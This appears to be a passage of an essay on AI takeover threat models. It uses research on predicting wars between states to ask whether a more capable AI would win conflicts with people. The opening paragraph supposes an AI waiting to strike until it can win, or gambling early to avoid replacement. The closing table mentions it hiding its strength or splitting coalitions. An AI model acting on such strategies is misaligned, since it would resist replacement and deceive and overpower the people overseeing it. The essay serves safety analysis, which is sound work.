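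A newly built AI would probably have less money and equipment than the people opposing it. If it expected to grow stronger, it would do best to avoid open conflict until it was likely to win. People who feared this would do best to force a conflict early, while they still had the advantage, provided they could tell what the AI intended. An AI that expected people to replace it soon would lose its chance by waiting, so it might prefer a risky attempt now to no attempt at all.

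Wars give some idea of how well people choose their contests. Lindley and Schildkraut propose that if states start wars intending to win them, the share of wars that initiators lose is a measure of miscalculation. The measure is imperfect because a government may rationally start a war it will probably lose if it expects the alternative to be worse. An initiator's record also depends on both its strength and how well it picks its wars. The same would be true of an AI's unbroken record in contests it chose itself.

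### Conflicts between states

Political scientists' attempts to predict the outcomes of disputes between states bear on Timothy B. Lee's objection about starting resources. The standard measure of relative military power is the capability ratio, which compares two states' material resources, such as troops, military spending, population and industry. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that this ratio predicted the outcomes of militarised disputes, which range from threats of force to full wars, barely better than random guessing.

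If material resources hardly predict who wins, a large advantage in resources may protect people less than Lee suggests. But the finding could mean either that strength matters little in such disputes or that the ratio measures strength badly, and Carroll and Kenkel's other results support the second explanation. They used machine learning to build a new score from the same data, and it predicted outcomes better by an order of magnitude. Since the ratio was barely better than guessing, a tenfold improvement could still leave many disputes unexplained. Using the new score in 18 earlier studies that had relied on the standard measure also usually improved the results.

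Other researchers have looked for factors the ratio leaves out. *The Balance of Power and War* describes a measure that subtracts the cost of keeping a population alive from a country's economic output, since a state can't spend that part on weapons. *Deficiency of Disparity* argues that broad measures are poor at predicting particular wars because the outcomes depend so much on military doctrine, geography, readiness and the ability to move forces abroad. Its cases include the war of 1904–05, in which Japan defeated the much larger Russian Empire.

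More detailed military theories haven't clearly done better. The Dupuy Institute, summarising an argument by the defence scholar Stephen Biddle, writes that nobody has found evidence for Lanchester's theory or for the rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. Lanchester's theory is a set of equations that predict each side's losses from the size of the opposing force.

Strength may also be a poor predictor of who wins wars even if it matters a great deal. States that agree about who would win have little reason to fight, because the weaker one can give way and spare them both a war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that war therefore requires uncertainty, and that researchers may learn to predict crises but will probably do little better than chance at predicting which crises become wars. The same reasoning applies to who wins. Suppose that in 80 of 100 disputes the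 weaker state sees that it would lose and backs down before anyone uses force, and that in the other 20 the two sides are closely matched. A researcher who studied only those 20 would find that strength predicted very little, although it had settled the other 80.

An AI that clearly outmatched its opponents might likewise get much of what it wanted without a fight, and data on wars would not cover such a case. The data are most relevant when each side thinks it has a reasonable chance of winning, and in those conflicts they give little reason for confidence in either side.

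Ratings based on past conflicts could not cover an AI that had never fought anybody. *Modeling “Effectiveness” in International Relations* applies the Bradley–Terry model to wars and disputes between states, estimating each state's ability from the conflicts it has won and lost. Even for states, there is less data than for chess players, who may have hundreds of recorded games against similar opponents. Most states fight few wars, often decades apart.

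### Effects of each feature

| Feature | Effect on the more capable side | Evidence | Main reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaos | Less certain if the result depends on events beyond the prediction horizon | Heninger's 12 bounces, and weather forecasts that fail after about ten days | Skilled players avoid the chaotic parts or keep correcting their course |
| Unpredictable people | Uncertain with one person, much more certain across many | The AI converted 48 percent of opponents, about 16 points more than human persuaders | Most of the effect faded within months, and at human speed the AI only tied |
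| Open rules | More certain if its advantage extends to the new options | Thought experiments by Yudkowsky and Arbital | People can use the new options too, and they have more money and force |
| Slow experiments and missing data | Less certain, especially in a short contest | Vaccine trials that took far longer than the design | Better-chosen experiments save time, and opponents face the same delays |
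| Several parties | Less certain until it outweighs everyone who might combine against it | The arithmetic of voting, and favourites with many rivals | It can hide its strength or divide the coalition |
| Repeated contests | Less certain if it must win every time, more certain if it needs one success | 0.95^50 is about 8 percent | Results may be linked, defenders learn, and people may catch a failed attacker |
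| Choice of contest | More certain if it can choose the time and the opponent | Poker professionals who look for weak players | The weaker side can gamble or force an early contest |
| Greater material resources | Only slightly more certain, judging by disputes between states | The capability ratio was barely better than guessing | A better score predicts more, and one-sided disputes often end without a fight |
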